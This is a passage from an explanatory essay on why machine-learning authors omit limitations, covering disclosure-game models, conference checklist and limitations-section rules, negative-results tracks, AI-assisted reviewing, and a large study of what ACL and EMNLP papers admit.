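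The size of this effect can be worked out for test results that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that a team has run the test and knows its result, and assume that running the test has nothing to do with how good the method is. Teams report results above some threshold x and hide results below it. Silent papers then come from two groups:

- Teams that never ran the test make up a share 1 − p of all teams, and their methods would score 0.5 on average.
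- Teams that ran it and hid the result make up a share p·x, and their results average x/2.

Readers who understand this will assign every silent paper the weighted average of the two groups:

[(1 − p)·½ + p·x·(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

A team whose result lies exactly at the threshold gains nothing by reporting or by hiding it, so this average must equal x. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

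p·x² + 2(1 − p)·x − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If half of all teams run the test, x is 0.41, so a team that has run it will hide any result below 0.41. If nine in ten run it, the threshold falls to 0.24. As p approaches 1, the threshold approaches 0 and the apple-box result returns. The formula also shows what happens across all papers:

| Teams that run the test | They hide results below | Papers that report a result | Papers that hide one | Papers with no test |
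|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

When more teams run a test, each of them finds it harder to stay silent about the result, but more teams have something to hide. As the share of teams that run the test rises from 50% to 90%, the share of papers with a hidden result therefore hardly changes. Hidden results become rare only when nearly every team runs the test. Readers still gain a great deal from the rise to 90%, because more than twice as many papers report a result.

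Readers underrate teams that never ran the test because other teams ran it and hid the results. When p is 0.5, the methods of teams that never ran the test would score 0.5 on average, but readers assume 0.41. Readers also assume 0.41 for the teams that hid their results, whose methods average about 0.21.

A conference could require the test, which would raise p to 1, and authors could then no longer hide a bad result by staying silent. It could also ask authors whether they ran the test. If they answer truthfully, those who say yes but give no result are in the same position as the seller with an unlabelled box, while those who say no get the 0.5 they deserve. Some authors would lie, and a false "no" is hard to expose without access to their files. But an author who would leave out a bad result may well be unwilling to deny in writing that they ran the test.

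Asking teams whether they ran a test could leave fewer of them looking for weaknesses, a drawback that requiring the test does not have. Teams have a reason to run the test as long as they can hide bad results. When p is 0.5, a team that runs it, reports good results and hides bad ones can expect readers to credit it with 0.59 on average, while a team that does not run it can expect 0.41. If every team has to say whether it ran the test, and readers assume the worst when a result is missing, both can expect 0.5. A team that cares only about its reputation would then skip the test if running it took any time or money.

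Readers sometimes learn later that a result was hidden. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, note that managers can reveal that they withheld information after investors learn bad news from another source. If the managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors fear, they probably had it all along. The team with the deception detector could make the same mistake. If outsiders reported that the detector seemed useless on long tasks, the team might reply the next day that the detector had caught 60% of the deceptive answers. Unless the team had run the test overnight, readers would know that it had withheld the figure.

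### Readers who do not treat silence as bad news

Authors can also benefit from staying silent when readers know they hold the information, because readers may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. Senders chose whether to disclose private information that was more or less favourable, and receivers then had to act on what they had learned, if anything. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed about each other.

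Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were right. Withholding worked on many receivers because they were not sceptical enough about missing information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

Even a few trusting readers can stop the unravelling. Go back to the case in which every team has run the test, and suppose that a share n of readers credit any silent paper with the overall average of 0.5. The other readers reason correctly and credit it with x/2, the average of the hidden results. If authors care about the average impression that they make, the threshold satisfies

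x = n·½ + (1 − n)·x/2

which gives x = n/(1 + n). If one reader in five is trusting, teams hide the worst sixth of results. If half of the readers are trusting, teams hide the worst third. The threshold can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when everybody is trusting.

A laboratory game is much simpler than a scientific paper, and peer reviewers have more practice than most people at looking for gaps. But papers seem to give readers even less of the feedback that might teach them to be suspicious. A player can learn within minutes what a silent sender was hiding, if the experimenters reveal it, while a reader may not learn what a paper left out until another team repeats the work years later, if ever.

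### Space, secrecy and competition

Disclosure also usually has a drawback for authors, which can stop them from reporting a result even when readers are suspicious and know that they have run the test. Kevin Smith traces this idea to two articles from the early 1980s. Suppose that reporting a result reduces an author's gain by c, on the same 0 to 1 scale. A team whose result x is at the threshold gets x − c if it reports and x/2 if it stays silent, so the two are equal when x = 2c. Teams therefore hide results below 0.2 when c is 0.1, and no team gains by reporting anything when c is 0.5 or more.

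Authors leave out known limits partly for lack of space. In a nine-page paper, a careful account of how a method fails may take up a page that they would rather use for another experiment, so poor results could go unpublished. Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out a scope limitation, because a sentence saying that all the data were Western music takes up one line.

Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts that a salesman holds. There is then an equilibrium (neither side gains by changing its behaviour) in which the salesman reports the most favourable facts. The buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, and so is not fooled.

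Suppose a team has ten independent test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and has room to report only three. The best three will average about 0.82. A reader who knows there were ten tests can estimate that the other seven average about 0.36, which brings the overall average back to 0.5, but a reader who does not know the number of tests cannot make this correction. Milgrom assumed that buyers could detect withholding, and mentioned an unknown number of facts as a promising problem.

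Companies also have a reason to withhold information that competitors might use. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of a firm's cash flows. He uses this concept to explain why managers disclose selectively.

Companies do appear to behave this way. In *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, Glaeser (2018) measured firms' reliance on trade secrets from their annual reports and later lawsuits, and also used the fact that US states passed a trade-secrets law at different times. Firms that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information but volunteered more information of other kinds, so someone who judged them by how much they published could have missed the change.

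Glaeser studied companies in general, and evidence about secrecy in machine-learning papers is thinner. The REAL ML tool gives the example of researchers who describe their settings but cannot share their proprietary code or data. They can at least state that the code is secret, so readers know that no outsider has been able to check it.

Competition can give a firm reason to disclose what it knows or to withhold it. Kevin Smith's notes distinguish between good news that discourages rivals, such as a breakthrough in production, and good news that attracts them, such as high demand for a product they could also sell. A firm has good reason to announce the breakthrough but may keep quiet about the demand. The argument could also apply to failures, since a company that has spent a year on an approach that does not work may prefer its rivals to spend a year on it too. This motive is plausible,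 but none of these studies shows AI companies acting on it.

Managers disclose bad news more often than the simple theory can explain. The notes cite a 2020 study that found this for earnings forecasts, and suggest that managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. Grossman deliberately left out such motives. He assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyer again, in order to make the strongest case for hiding information. Researchers usually write for the same readers again, which gives them some reason to be open. That reason may matter less to a doctoral student who needs one more accepted paper than to a professor who has published in the same field for decades.

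### Limitations that authors miss

The authors discussed so far knew about a bad result or knew that they had not run a test. Other authors leave out a limitation because they overlooked it. Readers cannot tell the two kinds of paper apart, but changing how reviewers treat candour would not make authors notice more limitations.

Smith and colleagues found that junior researchers reported far more difficulty recognising limitations than senior ones did. Several participants said it can take years to learn what to look for, partly because so few peer-reviewed machine-learning papers discuss limitations. Beginners therefore have to learn from advisers and mentors. A researcher whose first language is not English described recognising limitations as a "constant struggle".

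These difficulties are self-reported, and nobody compared the participants' papers with an independent list of weaknesses. Junior researchers may be more willing to admit difficulty. Most participants with more than five years' experience were confident that they could recognise limitations, but two who reported no trouble gave only narrow definitions, such as a lack of generality or robustness. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that senior researchers might also benefit from help. The evidence for this is weak, because someone who gives a narrow definition in an interview may still spot a bad experiment.

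Better evidence comes from participants whose papers already mentioned limitations. The interviewers asked them to look for new ones. The learning theory specialist, who had five to ten years' experience, was pleasantly surprised to find some after reading the tool's list of types, and said that every type applied to their own work and to machine learning in general. Participants who saw the list first stuck too closely to its examples, whereas those who first thought about their own decisions and constraints came up with ideas more freely.

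Several participants wished they had done the exercise earlier, because they would have changed their research plans. A team that notices during planning that all its data are in English can collect data in other languages, but by the time it writes the paper, it may only be able to admit the gap.

Authors who conceal limitations also make it harder for other researchers to notice limitations in their own work. A student who has read a hundred papers that never mention random seeds has little reason to wonder about the seed in the next one, or in their own experiments. Asking authors directly how many seeds they tried would help that student, and would make it harder for an author who had tried only one to conceal it.

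## What conferences require and how reviewers respond

Since 2021, NeurIPS has required authors to answer a checklist of questions about their work, including its limitations, reproducibility and broader impacts. It had introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a compulsory statement on broader impacts in 2020. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that they wanted authors to fix weaknesses in their work or at least document them, and to notice some they would otherwise have missed. The organisers put the questions in the paper template, hoping that authors would think about them early, but teams have often finished their experiments by the time they open it.

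### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS now asks authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions, answering each with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and an optional sentence or two of explanation. It rejects any paper that lacks the checklist without reviewing it. It encourages authors to discuss limitations in a separate section. They should state any strong assumptions and how well the results hold up when those assumptions fail, consider whether they tested on only a few datasets or with only a few runs, and describe the conditions in which the method does badly, such as poor lighting for a face-recognition program.

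On the NeurIPS checklist, answering "no" to the question about limitations means that the paper has limitations it does not discuss, and "n/a" means that it has none, which nobody could honestly claim if all research has limitations. NeurIPS tells authors that a "no" is acceptable if they justify it, and that it is not generally a reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS publishes the checklist with each accepted paper, whereas in 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues let authors leave it out of the final version.

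However, authors can answer "yes" to the question without lying even if they discuss only some of the limitations they know of. The robotics researcher who disclosed only a few, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel", could have answered "yes" truthfully.

In its checklist, NeurIPS also asks authors how much computing each run took, for an estimate of the total, and whether the whole project used more than the reported experiments did, for example because some attempts failed. The team in the earlier example tried ten equally good variants and reported only the best. If each run took 10 hours, a full answer would give 10 hours for the reported run and 100 hours for the project. Readers could then suspect that the team's score was the best of several, but they could not be sure, since the other 90 hours might have been spent fixing bugs. The team may also answer "no" and give no figures.

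### What the promise of fair treatment is worth

NeurIPS tells authors it understands their fear that reviewers will use complete honesty as grounds for rejection. It warns that reviewers may find an unacknowledged limitation, which could be worse, and adds that each author who is open helps establish openness as a norm. It also promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty. In the main track, it does this by telling them that they should generally reward authors for being upfront about limitations, not punish them. NeurIPS (2026) gives the same instruction to reviewers in its separate track for evaluations and datasets.

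A little arithmetic shows when the warning about reviewers should persuade an author. Let d be the fall in the chance of acceptance if the authors disclose a limitation, f the fall if they hide it and reviewers find it, and q the probability that reviewers find it. Hiding the limitation costs q·f on average, so authors who care only about acceptance do better by disclosing it when

q·f > d, or equivalently q > d/f

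Suppose that disclosing a limitation lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, while having reviewers discover an undisclosed one lowers it by 20. Disclosure then gives the paper a better chance if reviewers are more than 25% likely to find the limitation. Three reviewers working independently would reach that threshold if each had about a 9% chance of spotting it (1 − 0.91³ ≈ 25%), so disclosure would be the better policy even with rather careless reviewers.

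But reviewers can find some limitations more easily than others. They will nearly always notice that a team used only English text, so the team has little to gain by leaving that out. They cannot discover that the deception detector caught only 60% of deceptive answers in long tasks, because that figure is in the team's files. At most they can ask whether the team tested long tasks. For a hidden result like this, q is close to zero, and the warning gives authors almost no reason to disclose it. Those who do disclose it have to rely on the promise that reviewers will treat them fairly.

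Under this promise, reviewers should presumably still mark a paper down for a real weakness it discloses, such as a method having worked on only one dataset, as much as if they had noticed the problem themselves, and then give the authors some credit for pointing it out. The review form has no separate score for candour, but reviewers can give this credit under quality, which NeurIPS (2026) defines to include honesty about strengths and weaknesses. The same reviewer may still lower the overall score for "limited evaluation", which describes many stated limitations.

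### A compulsory section in language research

Conferences on natural language processing, the part of the field that deals with human language, have stricter rules. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main ones. One of them, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), made a limitations section compulsory in 2022, and the association's annual meeting had the same rule in 2023. Most papers for these conferences now go through a shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which treated the section as optional until December 2023 and now rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them.

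The limitations section comes after the conclusion and does not count towards the limit of eight pages, or four for a short paper. Authors therefore do not have to make room for it within the page limit, as they still do for limitations discussed in the main text at NeurIPS.

However, the extra space is only for describing limitations. ACL Rolling Review forbids new experiments, figures or analysis in the section, and may reject papers that break this rule. The rule is meant to stop authors from using the section to get round the page limit, but it also makes limitations harder to state exactly. To report the 60%, the detector team has to fit its tests on long tasks into the eight pages. If it leaves them out, it can say in the limitations section only that the detector may do worse on long tasks. Readers would take this for a guess, although the team knows something more exact.

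An editor can see at once whether a paper has a limitations section, but not whether the section is complete. ACL Rolling Review therefore also uses a checklist, though its editors complain that some authors answer "yes" to every question, including those that do not apply to their papers. Since December 2024, editors have been able to reject a paper without review if its checklist is badly completed. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the checklist answers for accepted papers also become public, starting with EMNLP 2025.

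Public answers could discourage authors from concealing how they chose their scores. *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023) lists the questions authors had to answer that year, including whether their paper makes clear if a score is the best of several runs, the average or a single run. A team that had reported the best of ten runs as if it were the only one would have had to admit this or give a false answer. Once a false answer is published, a former colleague or anyone who later sees the team's logs can check it against what happened.

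### ICML and ICLR

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and NeurIPS are the largest general conferences in the field. ICML does not ask for a limitations section in its 2026 instructions to authors, but it asks reviewers, in much the same words as NeurIPS, to say whether authors have discussed limitations adequately and to reward them for being upfront. Authors can learn this before they submit by reading the review form.

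ICML is stricter about position papers, in which authors argue for a view about the field. In the main text, these authors must describe at least one credible opposing view and respond to it. ICML lets authors who report experiments decide how much to say against their own results.

In its 2027 guidelines, ICLR requires a statement on the use of AI and recommends statements on ethics and reproducibility, but it neither requires nor recommends a limitations section. Authors may revise their papers while the reviewers are discussing them, and they get a tenth page for new results and discussion. If a reviewer points out a missing limitation, the authors can add it before the decision, which they cannot do at NeurIPS or ICML.

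| Venue | Separate limitations section | Space for it | If authors leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Encouraged | Within nine pages, or in an appendix | They may answer "no" on the checklist |
| ACL Rolling Review | Compulsory | Unlimited, outside the eight pages | Rejection without review |
| ICML 2026 | Not in the author instructions | Within eight pages, or in an appendix | No stated penalty |
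| ICLR 2027 | Not in the author guidelines | Within nine pages, or in an appendix | No stated penalty |

### Negative results at NeurIPS 2026

A limitations section lets authors admit weaknesses in otherwise successful work, but they have had fewer places to publish papers whose main finding is a failure. Since 2020, a workshop series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" has accepted papers about promising ideas that did not work, though a workshop paper usually does less for a researcher's career than a main-conference paper. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier research.

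NeurIPS (2026) asks everyone submitting to the main track to choose one of five contribution types. Most papers should be "General", and the others are for theory, for work on a specific practical need, for bold ideas that one paper cannot fully test, and for negative results. Reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret the criteria differently for each. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission.

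NeurIPS guidelines require a negative-results paper to analyse the failure in depth rather than just report a disappointing experiment. The analysis can be a proof, careful experiments guided by conjectures about the cause, or both. The finding must change how researchers approach an important question and contradict a widely held belief. NeurIPS describes the bar for significance and originality as high.

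The guidelines use linear classifiers to illustrate why a negative result needs to be surprising. These programs divide data into two groups with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, so they cannot separate two groups whose boundary is curved. Researchers can prove this result rigorously, explain it clearly and put it to use, but it would fail on originality because readers already know it or would not be surprised by it.

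Authors do not have to suggest a remedy, so a team that shows why a popular method fails can leave the solution to others. Without this rule, a reviewer could ask for a working alternative, and the paper would then have to contain a positive result.

NeurIPS gives two published papers as examples of the type. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017) proves that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot in general all hold at once. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) shows that the usual explanations of why older kinds of model work on new data do not account for the success of neural networks. Both overturned an assumption about the field, and neither reports the failure of its own new method.

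The detector team would have trouble meeting these standards. It could submit the 60% score as a negative result if it could explain why deception is harder to detect in long tasks, and if most researchers had expected detectors to work on them too. A paper that reported only the drop would lack the necessary analysis, and the result would not be surprising if others had already suspected that long tasks would be a problem, even though nobody had measured the drop before.

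Several other kinds of failure remain excluded:

- a reasonable idea that did not work for reasons the team could not identify
- a null result from a study too small to settle the question
- a failure that matters only to the few people who would have tried the idea
- a failed variant of a method that otherwise works, which could at most go in the appendix of the successful paper.

These ordinary failures are also the ones that other teams are most likely to repeat. In the earlier example of ten teams that each test the same useless idea, nine might find that it does not work. If few people had believed in the idea beforehand, none of the nine could claim to have overturned a popular belief.

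There is nonetheless a good argument for combining the demand for surprise with a demand for careful analysis. Suppose that researchers have good grounds to think there is a 90% chance that a method works. A team tests it in a study that would detect a real benefit 80% of the time and would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The team finds no benefit. The chance that the method works anyway is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 65%

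So there is a 65% chance that the surprising failure is a mistake and the method works after all. If researchers had given the method an even chance of working beforehand, that figure would be about 17%. The more surprising a negative result is, the better the study has to be. If the team could detect a real benefit 99% of the time, the 65% would fall to about 9%. A conference that selected negative results for surprise without also demanding rigour would publish many false ones.

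This argument supports the demand for rigour, but it does not show that NeurIPS should have asked for surprise. ACL Rolling Review sets a lower bar. It says that anyone reporting a result, positive or negative, must persuade reviewers that it is interesting and important. It welcomes reports that an earlier result does not hold up or extend to new settings, and reports of well-motivated ideas that did not work. It also names negative results as a common subject for four-page papers, which take less time to write.

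Authors with a moderately surprising failure may even do better to submit it to NeurIPS as a "General" paper. NeurIPS says in its general criteria that new insight from evaluating existing methods can be as original as a new method, and it does not describe the bar as high. But general reviewers also consider whether a paper tackles a difficult task better than earlier work, and they have no instruction that a remedy is unnecessary. Authors have to weigh these risks before submitting, because they can't change their choice afterwards.

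NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many negative-results papers it received or accepted, and both numbers are needed to judge the new paper type. If only a few such papers appeared at the conference, authors may not have written them or reviewers may have rejected them, and each problem would need a different remedy.

### Whether candour costs acceptance

In 2023, Rogers and colleagues asked reviewers not to penalise authors for thinking seriously about limitations, because later researchers need the information and a field that rewards only good news will lose credibility. Organisers seem to think there is a problem, but neither their instructions nor authors' fear of rejection shows what reviewers do.

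Rogers and colleagues also listed bad shortcuts that reviewers use to dismiss papers. One is that the results are negative. Another is that the authors tested their method only on a language other than English, so nobody can tell whether it would work on others. They point out that the same is true of research that covers only English. Reviewers who object to only one of these penalise a scope limitation according to which language the authors chose. The list comes from authors' complaints about reviews at recent conferences, so it is evidence that authors believed they had met these attitudes, but not of how often reviewers hold them. People whose papers are rejected may be too quick to blame the reviewer.

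The closest large-scale evidence concerns reproducibility rather than limitations. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed more than 10,000 sets of answers to a checklist that language conferences introduced in 2020. Authors used it to say whether they had reported what others would need to repeat their work, such as the settings of the learning program. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted at a higher rate.

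This finding does not show that "yes" answers improved anyone's chances. Careful, experienced teams probably report more details and also write better papers. Suppose that half of all submissions come from such teams, which get 35% of their papers accepted and answer "yes" to most questions 80% of the time. The other teams get 15% accepted and answer "yes" to most questions 40% of the time. Reviewers ignore the checklist completely. Then:

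- papers with mostly "yes" answers have an acceptance rate of (0.4 × 35% + 0.2 × 15%) / 0.6, or about 28%
- papers with fewer have a rate of (0.1 × 35% + 0.3 × 15%) / 0.4, or 20%.

The checklist appears to raise acceptance rates by eight percentage points, although it has no effect. The same mechanism could also hide a penalty. If reviewers lowered the acceptance rate of papers with mostly "yes" answers by three points, it would still be about five points higher than that of other papers.

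The answers also measure openness about details such as a program's settings, which is different from candour about limitations. Reporting settings makes a paper more useful and reveals nothing damaging, whereas admitting that a method fails in poor lighting gives reviewers a reason to doubt it. Reviewers could easily welcome the first kind of openness and punish the second.

ICLR is better suited to a study of this kind because it makes all submissions public after its decisions, including rejected ones, along with their reviews. Researchers could compare the limitations disclosed in accepted and rejected papers, and check whether scores changed when authors added a limitation during the discussion. NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if their authors agree, so a study of its public papers would miss most of those that candour might have hurt. Even with ICLR's complete records, researchers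 would have to account for the many other ways in which papers with long limitations sections differ from the rest.

### An experiment on the limitations text alone

No published experiment seems to have changed only what a paper says about its limitations and measured how reviewers respond. NeurIPS could run one, since its organisers already test the review process with randomised experiments that an ethics board approves. They would need papers with a genuine limitation that a reader could not easily infer, and the consent of the authors. They could then prepare each paper in three versions and assign reviewers to them at random:

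- Version A does not mention the limitation.
- In version B, the authors describe it in the limitations section.
- Version C has the same text as A, but the organisers tell reviewers about the limitation in a separate note.

Versions A and C would need a harmless paragraph as long as the limitation in B, so that reviewers did not react to the length of the section. The difference in scores between A and B is the one that matters to an author deciding whether to disclose a limitation, because it would show what the author loses or gains by disclosing one that reviewers would probably not have found.

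Comparing B with C would test whether reviewers follow their instructions. Reviewers know about the limitation in both cases, but only in B do they learn of it from the authors. If they reward candour, B should score higher than C. B could score above C but well below A. Reviewers would then be behaving as NeurIPS asks, but authors would still have reason to fear disclosure.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers' scores, on the scale from 1 to 6, have a standard deviation of one point, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2², or 392, reviews of each version. If half of the variation in scores comes from differences between papers, they could compare versions of the same paper and would need about half as many reviews.

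Effects on acceptance would be much harder to measure. To detect a fall in the acceptance rate from 25% to 22%, organisers would need about 3,100 papers in each group. NeurIPS receives enough papers, but it could hardly remove the stated limitations from thousands of them before deciding which to accept. Organisers could more realistically commission extra reviews that played no part in the decision. Reviewers might be more generous than usual if they knew their reviews did not count, so the organisers would have to let them believe otherwise and tell them the truth afterwards.

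### AI reviewers

Reviewers can now use language models, which might treat an admitted limitation differently than people do. ICML 2026 allows fairly broad use of language models in reviewing if a paper's authors consent. NeurIPS planned to let reviewers use one approved model on some of the papers they review and none on the rest. ACL Rolling Review can temporarily ban reviewers from submitting papers if they break its rules by relying on such models.

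*Are We There Yet?* (Ye et al., 2024) compared reviews by language models and by people with the limitations disclosed in the papers under review. The models' reviews were 4.5 times as consistent with those limitations as the human reviews were. An obvious explanation is that a model asked to list weaknesses can copy them from the limitations section.

The figure measures how much reviewers repeat the limitations that authors state, not how harshly they judge a paper for them. A model could repeat every stated limitation and still recommend the paper. A human reviewer could lower the score because of stated limitations that the written review never mentions. Because the figure is a ratio, it also does not show how much of a typical AI review comes from the authors' own admissions.

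Repeating disclosed weaknesses in reviews could still put candid authors at a disadvantage. Suppose two papers have the same five weaknesses, and one paper discloses four of them while the other discloses one. An AI reviewer that repeats everything disclosed and has a one-in-five chance of finding each remaining weakness will list 4.2 weaknesses on average for the candid paper and 1.8 for the other. A human reviewer who finds each weakness half the time, whether or not it is disclosed, will list 2.5 on average for both. An area chair who read only the AI reviews might conclude that the candid paper was much worse.

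The numbers in this example are invented, but there is some reason to doubt that AI reviewers reliably find undisclosed weaknesses. When Luo and colleagues gave a language model only the text of machine-written papers, it identified faulty projects no better than chance. A reviewer who sees only a paper's text depends heavily on what the authors choose to reveal.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers undervalued papers on critical topics, such as risk and fairness. If the models reacted against critical language in general, they might also give lower scores to authors who criticise their own work. But a model could mark down a paper about the dangers of face recognition without marking down one whose authors admit that their program fails in poor light.

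Both studies used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may repeat less or judge differently. This is easier to test with AI reviewers than with people, because it takes up no reviewer's time and puts nobody's paper at risk. Researchers could give a current model versions A, B and C of the same paper hundreds of times each, in separate sessions, and compare the average scores.

NeurIPS (2026) designed a trial for this year's conference that could also help, though it has a different purpose. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI help, free use of a language model with little guidance, or use with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The organisers record the final reviews and all messages between reviewers and the model, so they could count how often a listed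 weakness merely repeats the paper's own limitations section and check whether this happens more often when a reviewer has used the model. The comparison might understate the effect of handing the whole review to a model, because only consenting reviewers and authors take part and reviewers who may use the model do not have to.

AI systems can also look for omissions before a paper reaches reviewers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers to a language model that checked them against the NeurIPS checklist. Only the authors saw the results (NeurIPS, 2024), so they could learn of a weakness without alerting reviewers to it and had less reason to avoid looking. But authors who left out a real limitation after the model had identified it could no longer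 say that they had missed it.

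## What authors write, and what makes a stated limitation useful

Since late 2022, the main conferences on language research have required papers to include a limitations section. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the contents of 16,067 limitations sections from papers published at ACL and EMNLP between 2020 and 2025. The study covers the limitations that authors report, which may differ from those their work actually has.

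### Coding 16,067 sections

Researchers who analyse large amounts of text often label each passage with a code and then count the codes. Thaeprasit and colleagues began with 25 codes. Eighteen stood for kinds of limitation, such as high cost or scarce data. The other seven stood for things authors write in limitations sections that aren't limitations, such as plans for future work or reminders of good results.

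One language model split each section into passages, and a stronger one gave each passage one or more codes. The stronger model could propose a new code if none fitted. A model grouped the proposed codes, but the researchers decided which to add, merge or reject. They worked through the papers in four batches, starting with those from 2020 to 2022, and ended with 40 codes for limitations and 10 for other content.

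To check the model, the researchers coded 150 sections by hand. They found it hard to agree, scoring 0.644 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they counted the model as an extra annotator, the score was 0.647, so it disagreed with the researchers about as much as they disagreed with each other. The researchers then settled their differences by discussion. About 83% of the model's codes matched the agreed codes, and the model found about 81% of the agreed codes.

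This is good enough for large trends, but agreement varied by code. It was fairly good for scope limitations (0.64) and poor for "methodological constraints" (0.34), which are restrictions built into the design of a method. The hand-coding also started from the original 25 codes, so it is weaker evidence for the 25 the researchers added later.

### What authors admit

Before limitations sections became compulsory, fewer than 10% of papers had one. At EMNLP 2022, the first conference to require one, 97.8% did, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule, only 95 lacked the section. Fifty of these discussed limitations elsewhere, and the researchers found no such discussion in the other 45.

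The authors' most common admission concerned scope.

| What authors admitted | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The study covered only certain models, data, languages or settings | 62.9% |
| The method's design restricts it | 39.8% |
| The method needs a lot of computing power or memory | 20.5% |
| Results depend on the quality of an underlying model or earlier step | 15.9% |
| The method may not carry over to other settings | 15.0% |
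| There was too little data | 12.6% |
| The method did worse than a rival, or hardly better | 7.1% |
| Results depend heavily on settings or random seeds | 2.8% |
| Test data may have leaked into the training data | 1.8% |
| Others may be unable to reproduce the results | 1.1% |

The admissions at the bottom of the table tend to be more damaging than the one at the top. This doesn't show that authors hide them, because nobody knows how many of the papers had these problems. Perhaps few authors admit losing to a rival simply because papers with that result seldom get published.

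In 2020, about 30% of the limitations sections contained a scope limitation, and by 2025 more than 65% did. Methodological constraints became less common after 2021, and scope limitations overtook them at EMNLP 2022, when the section became compulsory. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against treating the rule as the cause. Large language models spread through the field at about the same time, which changed what researchers studied and what they could afford to test. The rule may still have played a part if authors who have to admit something choose the limitation that reflects least badly on their work, since "we tested only English" does not suggest that the method is bad.

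The mix of authors also changed. By subtraction, only about 260 of the 16,067 sections date from before the rule, including about 77 from 2020. Authors wrote these voluntarily, perhaps because they had an unusual flaw to explain. Once the rule made everyone else write one too, the share of scope limitations could have risen even if no author had changed habits. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, since a 30% share of 77 sections has a margin of error of about ten points either way. But these sections cannot show what other authors would have written in 2020.

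Thaeprasit and colleagues also divided scope limitations into types. The fastest-growing type concerned the size and choice of models. For example, authors would say that they had tested models only up to a certain size and that larger ones might behave differently. One paper stated a limitation of this type in 2020, and 17.5% of papers did in 2025. Admissions about language coverage rose from none in 2020 to 13% in 2022 and have stayed near that level. The researchers suggest that authors had become more aware of the field's bias towards English.

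Authors also now list more kinds of limitation without writing more. The median section has stayed between 138 and 150 words since the rule took effect, while the average number of kinds per paper rose from 1.63 at ACL in 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP in 2025. Dividing length by number of kinds gives roughly 87 words for each kind in 2020 and 46 in 2025. These conferences don't limit the section's length, so space cannot be the reason.

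Part of the increase may come from the coding. The researchers added 22 codes after the first batch, so the model could sort later papers into more categories. Since 2023, when most of those codes were in place, the average has stayed close to 2.9.

Authors in different areas admit much the same limitations. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 research areas and found a few clear exceptions. Papers on human-centred language research mentioned risks to society almost six times as often as expected, and papers on making models more efficient mentioned sensitivity to settings three and a half times as often. But only 32 of 1,160 combinations of area and limitation differed significantly from the average. Many of the others involved rare limitations, so real differences could have gone undetected. Still, when the researchers tried to group areas with similar limitations, about 88% of the papers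 landed in one group.

This similarity could mean that the areas share the same problems, or that authors copy the kind of section they have seen before. The second explanation would fit the interviews in which researchers said they followed the custom of other papers.

### Soft landings and preemptive buffers

Authors rarely state a limitation and stop. Thaeprasit and colleagues examined the passages immediately before and after each limitation. To find out what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the order of the passages within each paper 2,000 times. Each paper therefore kept the same number of passages about future plans, and only their position changed.

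When authors followed a limitation with a different kind of passage, they wrote about future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the shuffled papers. They explained why the limitation was hard to avoid 19.7% of the time, compared with 17.0%. The researchers call this pattern the "soft landing", and they call the opposite arrangement, in which authors mention strong results just before a limitation, the "preemptive buffer". Strong results made up 17.5% of the non-limitation passages directly before a limitation, compared with 11.8% by chance.

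Authors most often buffered the most awkward admission, that their method had done badly against others. They put a statement of strong results directly before it 23.3% of the time, compared with the 9.1% expected by chance.

The researchers acknowledge that neither pattern proves authors meant to soften anything. Any habitual ordering, such as ending a section with future work, would also make a pattern more common than in a random shuffle. A buffer can also be informative. "Our method won on eight of the ten tests but lost badly on the other two" begins with a strong result, and a reader learns more from the whole sentence than from its second half. The soft-landing effect is also fairly small, and many of the plans that follow a limitation would be there by chance.

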